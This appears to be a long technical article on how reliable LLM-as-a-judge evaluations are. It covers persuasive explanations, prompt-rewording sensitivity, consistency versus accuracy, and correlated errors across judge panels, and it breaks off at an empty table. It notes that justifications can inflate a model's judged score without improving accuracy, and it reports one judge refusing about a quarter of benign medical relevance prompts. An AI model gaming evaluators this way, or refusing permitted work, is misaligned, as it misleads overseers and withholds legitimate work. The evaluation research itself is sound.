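The researchers had a model write the persuasive explanations using 41 techniques, including flattery and threats, but these worked no better than a plain justification. All three kinds of explanation made the judges reject fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones. Overall accuracy therefore fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, which would hardly have revealed the drop in rejections.

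There are two ways a judge could come to accept more wrong answers. It might lose some of its ability to tell right from wrong, or it might demand less before it accepts any answer. Cai and colleagues separate these with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. It supposes that each answer gives the judge an impression of correctness, which is stronger on average for correct answers but varies so much that the two groups overlap. The judge accepts every answer whose impression exceeds some cut-off. The ability to discriminate, *d′*, is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, and *c* is the position of the cut-off. If *W* is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and *C* the share of correct answers it rejects,

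$$d' = z(W) - z(C), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(W) + z(C)\big]$$

where *z* converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A lower *c* means a looser standard.

With no explanation, the average rates in the table give *z*(0.424) = −0.19 and *z*(0.233) = −0.73, so *d′* is 0.54 and *c* is −0.46. With a plain explanation, *z*(0.297) = −0.53 and *z*(0.126) = −1.15, so *d′* is about 0.61 and *c* is −0.84. The judge discriminates about as well as before, but its cut-off is much lower. Cai and colleagues calculated both measures for each judge separately and found that plain explanations changed *c* by −0.39 on average, with a confidence interval well away from zero. The average change in *d′* was +0.04, with an interval from −0.16 to +0.26. This interval is wide relative to a *d′* of about 0.5, so discrimination may have changed moderately.

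The effect depended on what the explanation said. Vague text about "key visual elements" made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. The judges also used the images, since replacing them with blank ones lowered *d′* in 40 of 44 comparisons. Even on an easier set of questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations for wrong answers reduced the rejection rate from 84% to 77%.

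Two judges were exceptions. The content of the explanations hardly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when it had an explanation (38.5% with a plain one, 28.1% with none) and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But vague text also made it better at this, so the benefit didn't come only from the reasons given. On a different dataset, explanations made it accept more wrong answers.

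A looser standard does the most harm when people use the judge to estimate how good a system is. In the main set, 47% of the answers were correct. At the average rates, the judges would accept about 67% of the answers when shown no explanations and 78% when shown plain ones. A developer could raise a model's score by 11 or 12 points by having it justify its answers, without making any of them more accurate. Telling the judges to be conservative raised the rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter on average, but the effect varied, and one judge rejected slightly fewer wrong answers.

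## Measuring whether a verdict survives a reworded prompt

Telling a judge to be conservative changes what the prompt asks for, so the judge may be right to reject more answers. But a reworded prompt that asks for the same thing should not change any verdict. If a judge approves the 60-day coat reply under one such wording and rejects it under another, one verdict is wrong, and the shop's wording determined which one it got.

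Comparing a judge's verdicts under two wordings of a prompt gives a minimum error rate without any gold labels. If the verdicts differ on 20% of the items, at least one verdict in each differing pair is wrong, so the judge's error rate, averaged over the two wordings, is at least 10%. The test gives no maximum, because two matching verdicts can both be wrong.

### Running the test

The tester first words the same instruction in several ways. For the coat reply, one version might be "Does this reply state the return policy correctly? Answer yes or no", and another "Compare the reply with the return policy. Answer yes if the reply is right about it and no if it isn't". Both use the same two labels with the same meanings, and neither mentions tone or helpfulness.

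The next step is to check that the wordings ask the same thing. A good way to do this is to look for a reply that deserves a yes under one wording and a no under the other. If people can think of one, a judge that changes its verdict on that reply may be correct.

The judge then assesses the same items under each wording, with the same policy, model version and settings. If each item gets only some of the wordings, the tester should assign them at random. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report in *JudgeSense* that they rotated pairs of wordings in a fixed order while building their benchmark. The order happened to match the alternation of true and false statements, so the pair of wordings alone revealed the correct answer.

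The tester also reruns at least one wording unchanged, because even an identical prompt can produce a different verdict. Without this step, the tester would blame the wording for changes that would have happened anyway. Finally, the tester compares how often the verdict stays the same across wordings with how often it stays the same across repeats.

### The Judge Sensitivity Score

Bellibatlu and colleagues measure stability with the Judge Sensitivity Score, or JSS. For *n* items,

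$$\mathrm{JSS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta\big(J(p_i),\, J(p'_i)\big)$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* and *p′<sub>i</sub>* are prompts that contain item *i* under two different wordings, *J* is the judge's verdict, and δ is 1 if the two verdicts match and 0 if they don't. A score of 0.8 means that the verdict changed on one item in five. Despite the name, a higher score means a less sensitive judge.

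The corrected score subtracts repeat agreement:

$$\Delta\mathrm{JSS} = \mathrm{JSS} - \mathrm{JSS}_{\mathrm{rep}}$$

To get both terms, Bellibatlu and colleagues run each of the two wordings twice, which takes four calls per item. Here are their results for two judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which rated the coherence of texts from 1 to 5:

| Judge | Agreement across wordings | Repeat agreement | Corrected score |
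|---|---|---|---|
| claude-haiku | 0.792 | 0.998 | −0.206 |
| deepseek-v4-flash-ds | 0.628 | 0.630 | −0.002 |

Haiku almost never changes its rating when the prompt stays the same, but a new wording changes about one rating in five, so nearly all of those changes are due to the wording. DeepSeek's rating changes on 37% of the texts whether or not anyone rewords the prompt, so its corrected score is close to zero. A team that picked the judge with the corrected score nearest zero would therefore pick DeepSeek, even though its ratings are less stable than Haiku's.

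### How noise hides the effect of wording

The correction has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that for a given item the judge returns verdict *k* with probability *p<sub>k</sub>* under the first wording and *q<sub>k</sub>* under the second. Two runs of the first wording then agree with probability Σ*p<sub>k</sub>*², two runs of the second with probability Σ*q<sub>k</sub>*², and one run of each with probability Σ*p<sub>k</sub>q<sub>k</sub>*. Repeat agreement is the average of the first two, so the expected corrected score is

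$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k p_k q_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 + \sum_k q_k^2\Big)\Big] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2\Big]$$

It can't be positive except through sampling error, and it is zero only if the new wording leaves the probability of every verdict unchanged.

Because the corrected score squares each item's change in the probability of a yes, the same overall shift lowers the score much less when the judge is noisy. If a yes-or-no judge always repeats its verdicts under the same wording, and a new wording turns 20% of them from no to yes, its corrected score is −0.20. If a judge wavers on every item, and a new wording makes a yes 20 percentage points more likely on each, its corrected score is only −0.04, since 0.2² is 0.04, although the share of approvals has risen by the same 20 points.

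With 250 texts, sampling error alone can reach several hundredths, so DeepSeek's −0.002 doesn't rule out a shift of that size. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret a corrected score when repeat agreement is below 0.90. This rule excluded 11 of the 98 combinations of judge and task that had a score.

The software around a model can add noise too. Haiku was run again through an agent harness, a program that gave it the items in batches of fifty and offered no control over temperature. On coherence, agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560, and repeat agreement fell further, from 0.998 to 0.684. The corrected loss, which is the difference between the two rates, shrank from 0.206 to 0.124 even though the ratings had become less consistent on both measures. A developer should therefore run the test in the same software that will run the judge, and report both rates as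 well as the difference.

### Twenty-five judges and four tasks

The current version of JudgeSense has 880 items across four tasks. Judges mark 250 statements as correct or incorrect, rate 250 summaries for coherence, choose the more relevant passage in 250 pairs, and choose the better chatbot answer in 130 pairs. The passage pairs cover 50 search topics about COVID-19. Each task has five short instructions, and each item appears under two of them. In the two tasks with pairs, the judge sees each pair in both orders.

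Twenty-five models acted as judges, nearly all at a temperature of zero. Most are small or medium-sized, and none comes from OpenAI. The average losses, leaving out the judges with low repeat agreement, were:

| Task | Judges | Average corrected score | Loss above 0.02 after grouping by vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | −0.181 | Yes |
| Factual accuracy | 24 | −0.057 | Yes |
| Preference | 20 | −0.045 | Not established |
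| Relevance | 24 | −0.034 | Not established |

Bellibatlu and colleagues test whether the loss exceeds 0.02, which they consider the smallest loss that matters in practice. Testing whether the average differs from zero would mean little here, because the expected score is negative whenever two wordings differ at all in their effect. They chose the 0.02 threshold after seeing the results for the first judge. With a threshold of 0.05, only coherence would have passed.

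Grouping the judges by vendor makes the test stricter. Three sizes of Qwen 3 share much of their training, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence about language models. When the researchers treated all the judges as independent, their estimates looked 1.4 to 1.6 times as precise as they should have, and all four tasks passed. Once they grouped the judges by vendor, the results for preference and relevance were too uncertain to show whether the loss exceeded 0.02.

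Coherence stands out partly because judges rate it on a five-point scale, which accounts for more than half of its loss. The choice of judge also matters, since the least and most sensitive judges differ by 0.270 on coherence. Larger models aren't reliably more stable. On relevance, the Qwen 3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 0.032, 0.004 and 0.036.

Rewording can also affect whether a judge answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of the relevance prompts, which concern medical research, while Haiku refused none. The main analysis leaves out every pair with a refusal, but those pairs may differ from the rest. Sonnet's agreement across wordings could have been from 0.486 to 0.746, depending on how it would have answered the prompts it refused.

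### The inverted question

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the data from an earlier version of the benchmark, mainly because one of the five instructions for factual accuracy reversed the meaning of "yes". Four asked whether a response was correct, while the fifth asked whether it contained errors. A judge that answered both questions correctly therefore gave opposite answers, which was scored as instability.

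Eight of the nine judges in that version each appeared to change their verdicts on 37% of the items. Such different models were unlikely to share the same rate by coincidence, which suggested that the test itself was causing the apparent changes. After the researchers corrected for the inverted question, those eight judges' verdicts were consistent on every item.

GPT-4o mini had checked the wordings beforehand and rejected only six of the pairs for this task, although about 50 of the 125 included the inverted question. If all six were among those 50, about 44 of the remaining 119 pairs (about 37%) were faulty.

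The earlier version also showed the two candidates in a fixed order. Eight of the nine judges picked the first candidate every time on both choice tasks, and so received a perfect score for stability. That version had no repeat runs either, so it couldn't separate the effect of wording from noise. A later version added repeats but tested only three judges, all from Anthropic. From those results, the researchers concluded that the task matters more than the judge, but they withdrew that claim after testing 25 judges.

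The current wordings pass an automatic check that both prompts in each pair ask for the same answers, in the same direction, and concern the same quality. The researchers acknowledge that such a check can't establish that two wordings mean the same thing. Nobody independently rated the 40 pairs, but all the instructions are public and short enough for readers to compare. The coherence instructions differ in little more than word order. The preference instructions ask for the "better" response, the "stronger" one or the one "of higher quality", which most people would probably treat as the same question.

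### The prompt lottery

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), a study from the freelancing company Upwork, found a much larger effect. The researchers took published judge prompts, had Claude 3 Opus write four alternatives to most of them, and ran the resulting sets of five across 12 datasets. They tested five models and five wordings on 33 combinations of dataset and criterion, for a total of 825 conditions, with the temperature close to zero.

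Their main measure is Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters. Here, each of the five wordings counts as a rater. They compare the result with two baselines. In the first, each model judged 100 items five times with an unchanged prompt, and kappa was 0.89. In the second, at least three of ten people rated each of 650 items using the same reworded instructions as the models, and kappa was 0.80.

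The paper's text gives an average of 0.24 for the models under rewording, but the results in its main table average 0.40. The table's figure is safer to use because it can be checked against the results for each model and criterion. These range from 0.26 for the overall quality of a dialogue to 0.69 for whether an answer follows from the evidence supplied.

The human baseline is demanding in one respect, since it includes differences between people as well as between wordings. It is also hard to interpret, because Subasic and colleagues say they normalised the human figures to a range from 0 to 1, whereas kappa can fall to −1. If they rescaled it linearly, 0.80 corresponds to an ordinary kappa of 0.60. The models would still be less consistent than the people, but the gap would be half as large.

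In the same study, repeated runs of an unchanged prompt had a kappa of only 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7, a common setting for everyday use. Random variation can therefore reduce agreement about as much as rewording does at a temperature near zero. Anyone who tests several wordings at such a temperature without repeating each one could easily mistake random variation for an effect of the wording.

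The researchers also ranked four models under each of the five wordings to see whether rewording changes which model wins. When the judge graded the correctness of answers to SQuAD v2 reading questions, 43% of the models' positions differed between wordings, and the top model changed. When it graded everyday dialogues for general quality, the ranking never changed, even though the verdicts for that kind of grading were among the least stable. A new wording can apparently make a judge stricter or more lenient towards every model without changing their order. When models are nearly equal, a small shift that affects some more than others can reorder them.

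### One question or two?

One of the original prompts asks whether a response is understandable, and an alternative asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". Subasic and colleagues describe these as the same content with a different emphasis. Kappa for this set of wordings averaged 0.31.

The two questions differ slightly. Suppose the shop's assistant answers the customer with a 90-word sentence of legal prose about the return window. A patient reader can understand it but won't find it easy to comprehend, so the answer is yes to the first question and no to the second. The researchers nearly concede this in an appendix, where they write that the longer phrase subtly raises the threshold. But the full prompt also includes an instruction for the judge to answer yes "if understandable", which brings the second question closer to the first.

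Counting the changes in each direction separately would help. Anything easy to comprehend is also understandable, so a judge that calls something understandable but not easy to comprehend may be consistent. Only the reverse, calling something easy to comprehend but not understandable, is a contradiction and therefore clear evidence of instability.

Other sets of wordings differ more. The largest drop in kappa, 0.70, came from prompts for grading general quality from 1 to 10. One prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. Another lists coherence, informativeness and meeting the user's needs, and a third lists clarity, usefulness and appropriateness. A judge that follows its instructions should sometimes give different scores under these prompts, because a creative but confusing answer does well under the first and badly under the third. In the set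 for checking a summary against its source, one of the five prompts includes a reference summary, which gives the judge additional evidence.

Subasic and colleagues checked whether the paired prompts were equivalent. People rated how far each pair required the same task, with an average of 76 out of 100, and a program that measures similarity of meaning gave an average of 0.93 out of 1. But a rating of 76 allows for real differences, and a similarity score mainly shows that two texts are about the same subject. It would probably also be high for the questions "Is this correct?" and "Is this incorrect?" The study found almost no relation between a pair's similarity score and how well the verdicts agreed. The researchers take this as a sign that judges react to superficial features, but it could equally mean that the score doesn't capture the differences in meaning that matter, especially since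 nearly all the pairs scored between 0.92 and 0.95.

The fairest test uses the prompts with the closest wordings. All five prompts for grading an answer against a correct one include the same conditions: every key fact must be present, nothing may contradict the reference, and extra information is allowed. Kappa on these was 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B but 0.20 for Qwen3-VL. The five prompts for checking an answer against evidence are similarly close, and kappa on those was 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5 and 0.55 for GPT-4o. So rewording the same question changes some judges' verdicts a good deal and others' hardly at all.

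### Why the two studies differ so much

A fall in kappa from 0.89 to 0.40 can't be compared directly with a loss of between 0.03 and 0.18 in raw agreement, because the two measures use different scales. If a judge approves 90% of a shop's replies under every wording, chance agreement is again 82%. Suppose repeated runs of the same prompt agree on 98% of the replies, and runs with reworded prompts agree on 90%. Raw agreement then falls by 0.08, while kappa for the same verdicts falls from 0.89 to 0.44.

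The same loss of agreement lowers kappa less when the verdicts are balanced. In JudgeSense, half of the factual statements are true, so a decent judge returns yes about half the time and chance agreement is near 50%. The average loss of 0.057 on that task therefore lowers kappa by about 0.11. Subasic and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which rewording the guidelines lowered agreement among human annotators by similar amounts, 0.09 and 0.11, though on different tasks.

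In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) report an extreme case in which kappa fell towards zero even though raw agreement was substantial. Most of the texts in their study were human-written references that deserved high marks.

Using five wordings instead of two lowers agreement considerably if all the verdicts have to match. If each wording independently departs from the judge's usual yes-or-no verdict on 10% of the items, two wordings agree on 82% of them and all five agree on only 59%. But Fleiss' kappa averages over pairs of wordings, so adding more doesn't automatically lower it. The number of wordings therefore explains less of a difference in kappa than one might expect. Bellibatlu and colleagues also spread five wordings over their items, although each item gets only two.

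The rest of the gap probably comes mostly from the prompts. The instructions in JudgeSense are one or two sentences long and keep the labels and the criterion fixed. Those in the Upwork study also vary the role given to the judge, the list of criteria and the description of each score. Its larger effect is a good reason for teams that write their own judge prompts from scratch not to assume that their results will be comparable, but it is a poor estimate of the effect of rewording a prompt without changing its meaning.

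### Is prompt sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of modern models' apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score the answers. Many benchmarks accept only one answer format, or ignore what the model writes and compare the probabilities it assigns to the options. A reworded prompt may lead a model to write "the second option" instead of "B", and a scoring program that accepts only "B" then marks a correct answer as wrong.

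One study gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks under 12 wordings and scored most of the answers twice, once with the usual rules and once with a model judge that had the correct answer. For Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy under the usual rules ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the wording, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The rankings of four open models also became steadier, with the average correlation between wordings rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, where the scoring program can recognise equivalent expressions, both methods gave similarly stable results.

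This is a strong objection to many older claims about prompt sensitivity, but Hua and colleagues reworded the questions that the tested models answered, not the instructions that the judge followed. Bellibatlu and colleagues stress that a judge picks a label from a small set instead of composing an answer. A change in its rating from 4 to 3 therefore can't be the result of a scoring program failing to recognize a synonym.

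A judge can also appear sensitive to rewording when it fails to return a clean label, because JudgeSense counts an unreadable response as a disagreement. On relevance, 33% of Sonnet's responses were unreadable under one group of wordings and 12% under the other, so its apparent sensitivity was partly due to formatting. The researchers noticed this and excluded the result from their comparisons. Anyone who repeats the test should report unreadable responses separately.

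A model's average score can also stay stable while its individual answers change with the wording. In the study by Hua and colleagues, human annotators checked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 wordings. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong, which the researchers present as strong agreement. For the other 27%, the wording determined whether the model answered correctly. These changes mostly cancel out in a benchmark score, but a model judging a customer's complaint could still reject it because of how the prompt was worded.

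### Translated instructions and edited answers

Mehrabi and colleagues compared nine prompting strategies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or giving the judge a role, across four judges and 27 languages. Their 1.07 million scores show that a prompt can affect different judges in opposite ways. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, the choice of strategy 1.2%, and the combination of the two another 5.6%. Switching strategies changes a prompt more than paraphrasing it does, so these scores don't strictly measure stability under rewording.

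Translating the instructions into the language of the text is the strategy most like a rewording, since it should keep the meaning. It raised the scores Gemma 3 gave by an average of 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. For Yoruba texts, Aya's average fell by more than two points. Native speakers had checked only some of the translations, so bad translations may explain a few of these shifts. Gemma's rise may not be specific to translation, because its scores under the plain English prompt were unusually low, including an average of 2.29 for reference answers in question answering, and most of the other strategies brought them into line with those of the other judges. A test of wordings on one judge is therefore weak evidence about another, and a judge that is stable in English may not be stable in other languages.

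The *Judge Reliability Harness*, a free set of tests from the RAND Corporation, changes the judged response and keeps the instruction fixed. It therefore measures invariance, not stability, but it also repeats identical inputs, so the same correction is possible. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, tried it on four judges. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the judges:

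| Benchmark | Response repeated unchanged | Response paraphrased | Three changes of layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE (student essays) | 37.5% | 60.0% | 35.0% to 52.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful content) | 68.2% | 71.7% | 50.0% to 61.7% |
| FORTRESS (security risks) | 83.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% to 82.5% |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes, such as extra blank lines, generally disturb judges more than paraphrasing does, with FORTRESS as the exception. The first column supports this only for HarmBench, where layout changes lowered the score by 7 to 18 points compared with plain repetition and paraphrasing didn't lower it. On the essays, the judges did worse with unchanged responses than with paraphrased ones, so the low scores after layout changes can't be attributed to layout. The samples also contain only about ten responses per benchmark, and the scores include the judges' ordinary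 mistakes because they compare each verdict with an expected label instead of the judge's own earlier verdict.

### Combining several wordings

If no single wording is clearly right, a tester can use several and combine the verdicts. Subasic and colleagues tried this with five wordings on three datasets with public human ratings. With the original prompt alone, the judges' scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.42 to 0.49, and the best single wording did hardly better. Averaging the scores from all five raised the correlation to 0.54 or 0.55. Taking the most common score instead gave 0.44 to 0.47, no clear improvement on a single prompt.

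Their best results, 0.55 to 0.63, came from accepting a score only if more than half of the wordings produced it. The comparison seems to favour this method because it drops items without a majority, which are likely to be the hard ones. On tasks with a rating scale, only 59% of items had a majority. When the researchers kept all the items and used the average wherever there was no majority, the correlation was lower than with simple averaging on two of the three datasets. Disagreement between wordings may be more useful for flagging items that a person should check.

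The gain from averaging over different wordings may come only from smoothing out random variation, which five runs of one prompt would also do. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the two. At a temperature near zero, repeated runs differ much less than reworded ones, so different wordings probably do help, but a fair test would give both methods the same number of calls. Neither method can correct a mistake that the judge makes under every wording.

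Five wordings also take five times as many calls as one. To reduce the number of calls, the researchers trained a small classifier to predict which items need more than one wording, and they estimate that it lowers the average to two calls per item. But they assume that the first verdict always matches the majority. On tasks with a rating scale, it matched for only 44% of the items. With that match rate and the classifier's error rates, the average would be about three calls.

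## Whether stable verdicts are correct verdicts

A judge may make some mistakes under every wording of the prompt. If such mistakes are rare, a team could trust every verdict that stays the same when the prompt is reworded and have a person review only the others, but if they are common, this approach would miss most of the judge's errors.

### The case for trusting consistency

Measuring consistency doesn't require gold labels, which are hard to get in some fields. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, give the example of finance, where confidentiality and regulation often prevent companies from sharing labels.

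There is also a reason to expect consistent answers to be correct. A calculation can go wrong in many ways but has only one right result, so if several attempts reach the same number, that number is probably right. Suppose a question has 1,000 possible answers and a model's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, two runs agree about 90% of the time. If it is right 5% of the time, they agree about 0.3% of the time.

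Many judges choose between only two verdicts, though, so any two wrong verdicts on the same item agree. If a judge is right about an item with probability *p*, two runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 90.5% whether the judge is right 95% of the time or wrong 95% of the time. For a yes-or-no judge, consistency is therefore evidence of accuracy only if the judge is right more often than wrong on most items. That assumption is often reasonable, but repeated runs cannot confirm it, however many there are.

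### Consistent errors on exam questions

Zhang and colleagues measured consistency and correctness together. They took 200 questions from each of four sets: two levels of the Chartered Financial Analyst exams, the Chartered Market Technician exams, and FinQA, whose questions require calculating figures from financial tables. A language model then altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering the options, and wrote three versions for each type of change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the original and altered questions. For each type of change, the researchers scored how well the answers to the original and its three versions agreed, from 0 to 1, and counted a score of at least 0.8 as consistent.

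These are answers to questions, not verdicts on other texts, so they are only indirect evidence about judges. The 23,170 observations divide as follows:

| | Correct | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 8.7% |

Consistency is informative here, since an inconsistent answer is almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one. But 60% of the errors (1,213 of 2,014) are in consistent answers, because these are nearly nine times as common. A company that accepted only consistent answers would cut its error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%.

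The percentages are less precise than they would be if each of the 23,170 observations came from a different question. There are only 800 questions, so each counts about 29 times on average, and a single question that a model always gets wrong can add many consistent errors.

Zhang and colleagues also report that raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowers the share of observations that are both consistent and wrong only from 7.2% to 5.05%. For multiple-choice questions, this result follows largely from their formula, although they take it as a sign that the problem is structural. Four identical answers score 1, and three identical answers and one different answer score 0.59. No set of four answers can score between those values, so every threshold from 0.6 to 1 selects the same observations.

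This affects another of the paper's main results, that 77.7% of the consistent errors were identical across every variant. On a multiple-choice question, a score of 0.8 already requires four identical answers. The other 22.3% amount to 271 errors, which is exactly the number of consistent errors on FinQA, the only set without answer options. The 77.7% therefore seems to be the share of consistent errors that came from multiple-choice questions. The errors were still at least as consistent as the figure suggests, because about 96% of them had a perfect consistency score.

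On FinQA, 83% of the errors were consistent, compared with 48% to 60% on the multiple-choice sets. This is evidence against the idea that errors scatter, and FinQA is the best test of that idea because a wrong figure could be almost any number. A model may misread the same table in the same way each time. Some of these errors may also come from wrong gold labels, since a model that kept giving the right figure would be marked wrong every time.

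A second model would not have caught many of these errors. Of the 4,264 items that both models answered, both were consistently wrong on 159. Zhang and colleagues calculate that 45 would be expected if the models erred independently, but that baseline appears to cover errors of every kind, not just consistent ones. If each model made consistent errors at a rate of about 5%, chance would produce about 12 shared ones, so the excess is probably larger than reported. Some overlap is natural because hard questions are hard for both models, but whatever the cause, shared errors make it harder for a company to use one model to catch another's mistakes.

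*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) gives somewhat more support to the scattering argument. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from three models in the GPT-4.1 family, 50 for each question. How often a model's answers agreed was correlated with whether its most common answer was correct. The rank correlation was 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. It was higher on AIME for every combination of model and prompt.

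The most consistent of the three, GPT-4.1, was no more accurate on GPQA than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. Some of this agreement was on an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's majority choice had the same content in every order on only 35% of them.

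### Judges that repeat themselves

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) gives direct evidence about judges. Two small models each scored 300 answers three times, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times to 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5 7B to 92.3%. But Llama's scores were 27.7 points away from the average of nine human raters, compared with 18.6 for Qwen's. Llama's scores also correlated less with the human scores (0.28 compared with 0.34), though the confidence intervals for the correlations overlap so much that this difference could be due to chance.

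Llama scored the answers 23 points too high on average, a systematic error that repeated runs can't reveal. The comparison shows that the more consistent judge can be the less accurate one, but two judges are too few to show how consistency and accuracy are usually related. The answers also all came from a version of GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards.

The most repeatable judge in Norman and colleagues' broader comparison was Qwen 3 8B, with a chance-corrected repeat agreement of 0.992 on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers. On the same set, it favored the answer in one of the two positions in about 69% of comparisons, though neither position should have had an advantage. On JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct, its chance-corrected agreement (kappa) with the gold labels was only 0.289, the third lowest of 21 judges.

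Qwen is an extreme case. Norman and colleagues list repeat agreement on JudgeBench for 17 of the judges, and the rank correlation between those figures and kappa works out at about 0.37, or about 0.62 without Qwen. More repeatable judges therefore tend to be more accurate, but Qwen was the most repeatable, so a buyer who chose on repeatability alone would have picked it.

Swapping the order of the two answers is far more informative than repetition. Among the same 17 judges, the rank correlation between kappa and the share of verdicts that stay the same after a swap is about 0.89. This is partly arithmetic, because a judge that changes its verdict after a swap must be wrong in one of the two orders. Still, like repetition, the test needs no gold labels, and it also exposes a preference for one position, which repetition can't. Qwen changed 37% of its JudgeBench verdicts after a swap, and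 Claude Opus 4.6 changed 2%.

### A statistic that gives a perfect judge the same score

Researchers have also borrowed reliability statistics from educational testing. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) explains how these statistics can describe the material being judged while appearing to describe the judge. One of them, KR-20, measures whether the questions on a test rank the test-takers consistently. When a judge grades answers against a checklist, the answers correspond to the test-takers and the checklist items to the questions.

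Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short science answers against checklists of ten points each. Zhu had constructed the answers and so knew the correct verdict on every point. Haiku was right about 95% of the points, but KR-20 for its verdicts was only 0.522. KR-20 for the correct verdicts was 0.523, so a judge that never made a mistake would have scored almost the same. One paper that Zhu criticises treats a score below 0.7 on a related measure as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge.

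KR-20 is high when some answers satisfy most of the checklist and others satisfy little of it, and low when all the answers are about equally good, no matter who grades them. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. KR-20 still ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

A judge's mistakes can even raise KR-20. If the judge is too generous about every point in some answers, those answers get higher totals and the points appear more consistent with each other. Another statistic in the study, which people could easily mistake for the accuracy of pass-or-fail decisions, was only 0.54 to 0.68 for perfect verdicts.

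Comparing Haiku's verdicts with the gold labels is much more useful. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present, so it is too lenient and almost never too harsh. A tester who still wants to report KR-20 can follow Zhu's advice and calculate it for the gold labels too. Doing so here would have shown that the KR-20 of 0.522 was not evidence against Haiku.

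### How many votes is a panel worth?

One judge's consistency is weak evidence that its verdicts are correct. Agreement among several judges may be stronger evidence, depending on how independent their errors are. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. If all five fail on the same items, the majority is right only 80% of the time.

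Repeated runs of one model tend to make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimates how strongly errors are correlated between runs of the same judge, on a scale where 1 means that the judge gets each item either always right or always wrong. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, the paper's formula predicts that a majority vote over five runs of a judge with 80% accuracy would still be right 80% of the time.

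Yang and colleagues' predictions of panel accuracy are better evidence of this than the example they give. Predictions that assumed independent votes missed the panels' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on one dataset and 9.3 on another, while those that allowed for the correlation missed by 0.8 and 0.4. The example is their smallest judge, whose accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. It is a poor illustration because the judge was choosing between two answers and was wrong more often than right, so independent votes would have made the majority less accurate.

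Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. A standard formula from survey sampling converts *n* judges, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine judges from seven model families. Each judge decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to checking a claim against a source. The gold label for each item was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes.

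All nine members of the panel agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimity was still informative, because the panel was wrong on 28% of all the items and on 37% of those with any disagreement. The unanimous items made up about a third of the total and accounted for about a tenth of the panel's errors.

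Rewording the prompt for all nine judges left the number of effective votes almost unchanged at 2.17, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94, so the judges' shared mistakes didn't come from the wording of one prompt. Kohli also found that the panel scored 72.0%, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%, but identifying the best member requires gold labels. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only about 2.6 effective votes but still outperformed every individual configuration.

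The number of effective votes measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how good the judges are. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, make this clear with several panels that compared the same 400 pairs of answers:

| Panel | Average accuracy of its judges | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
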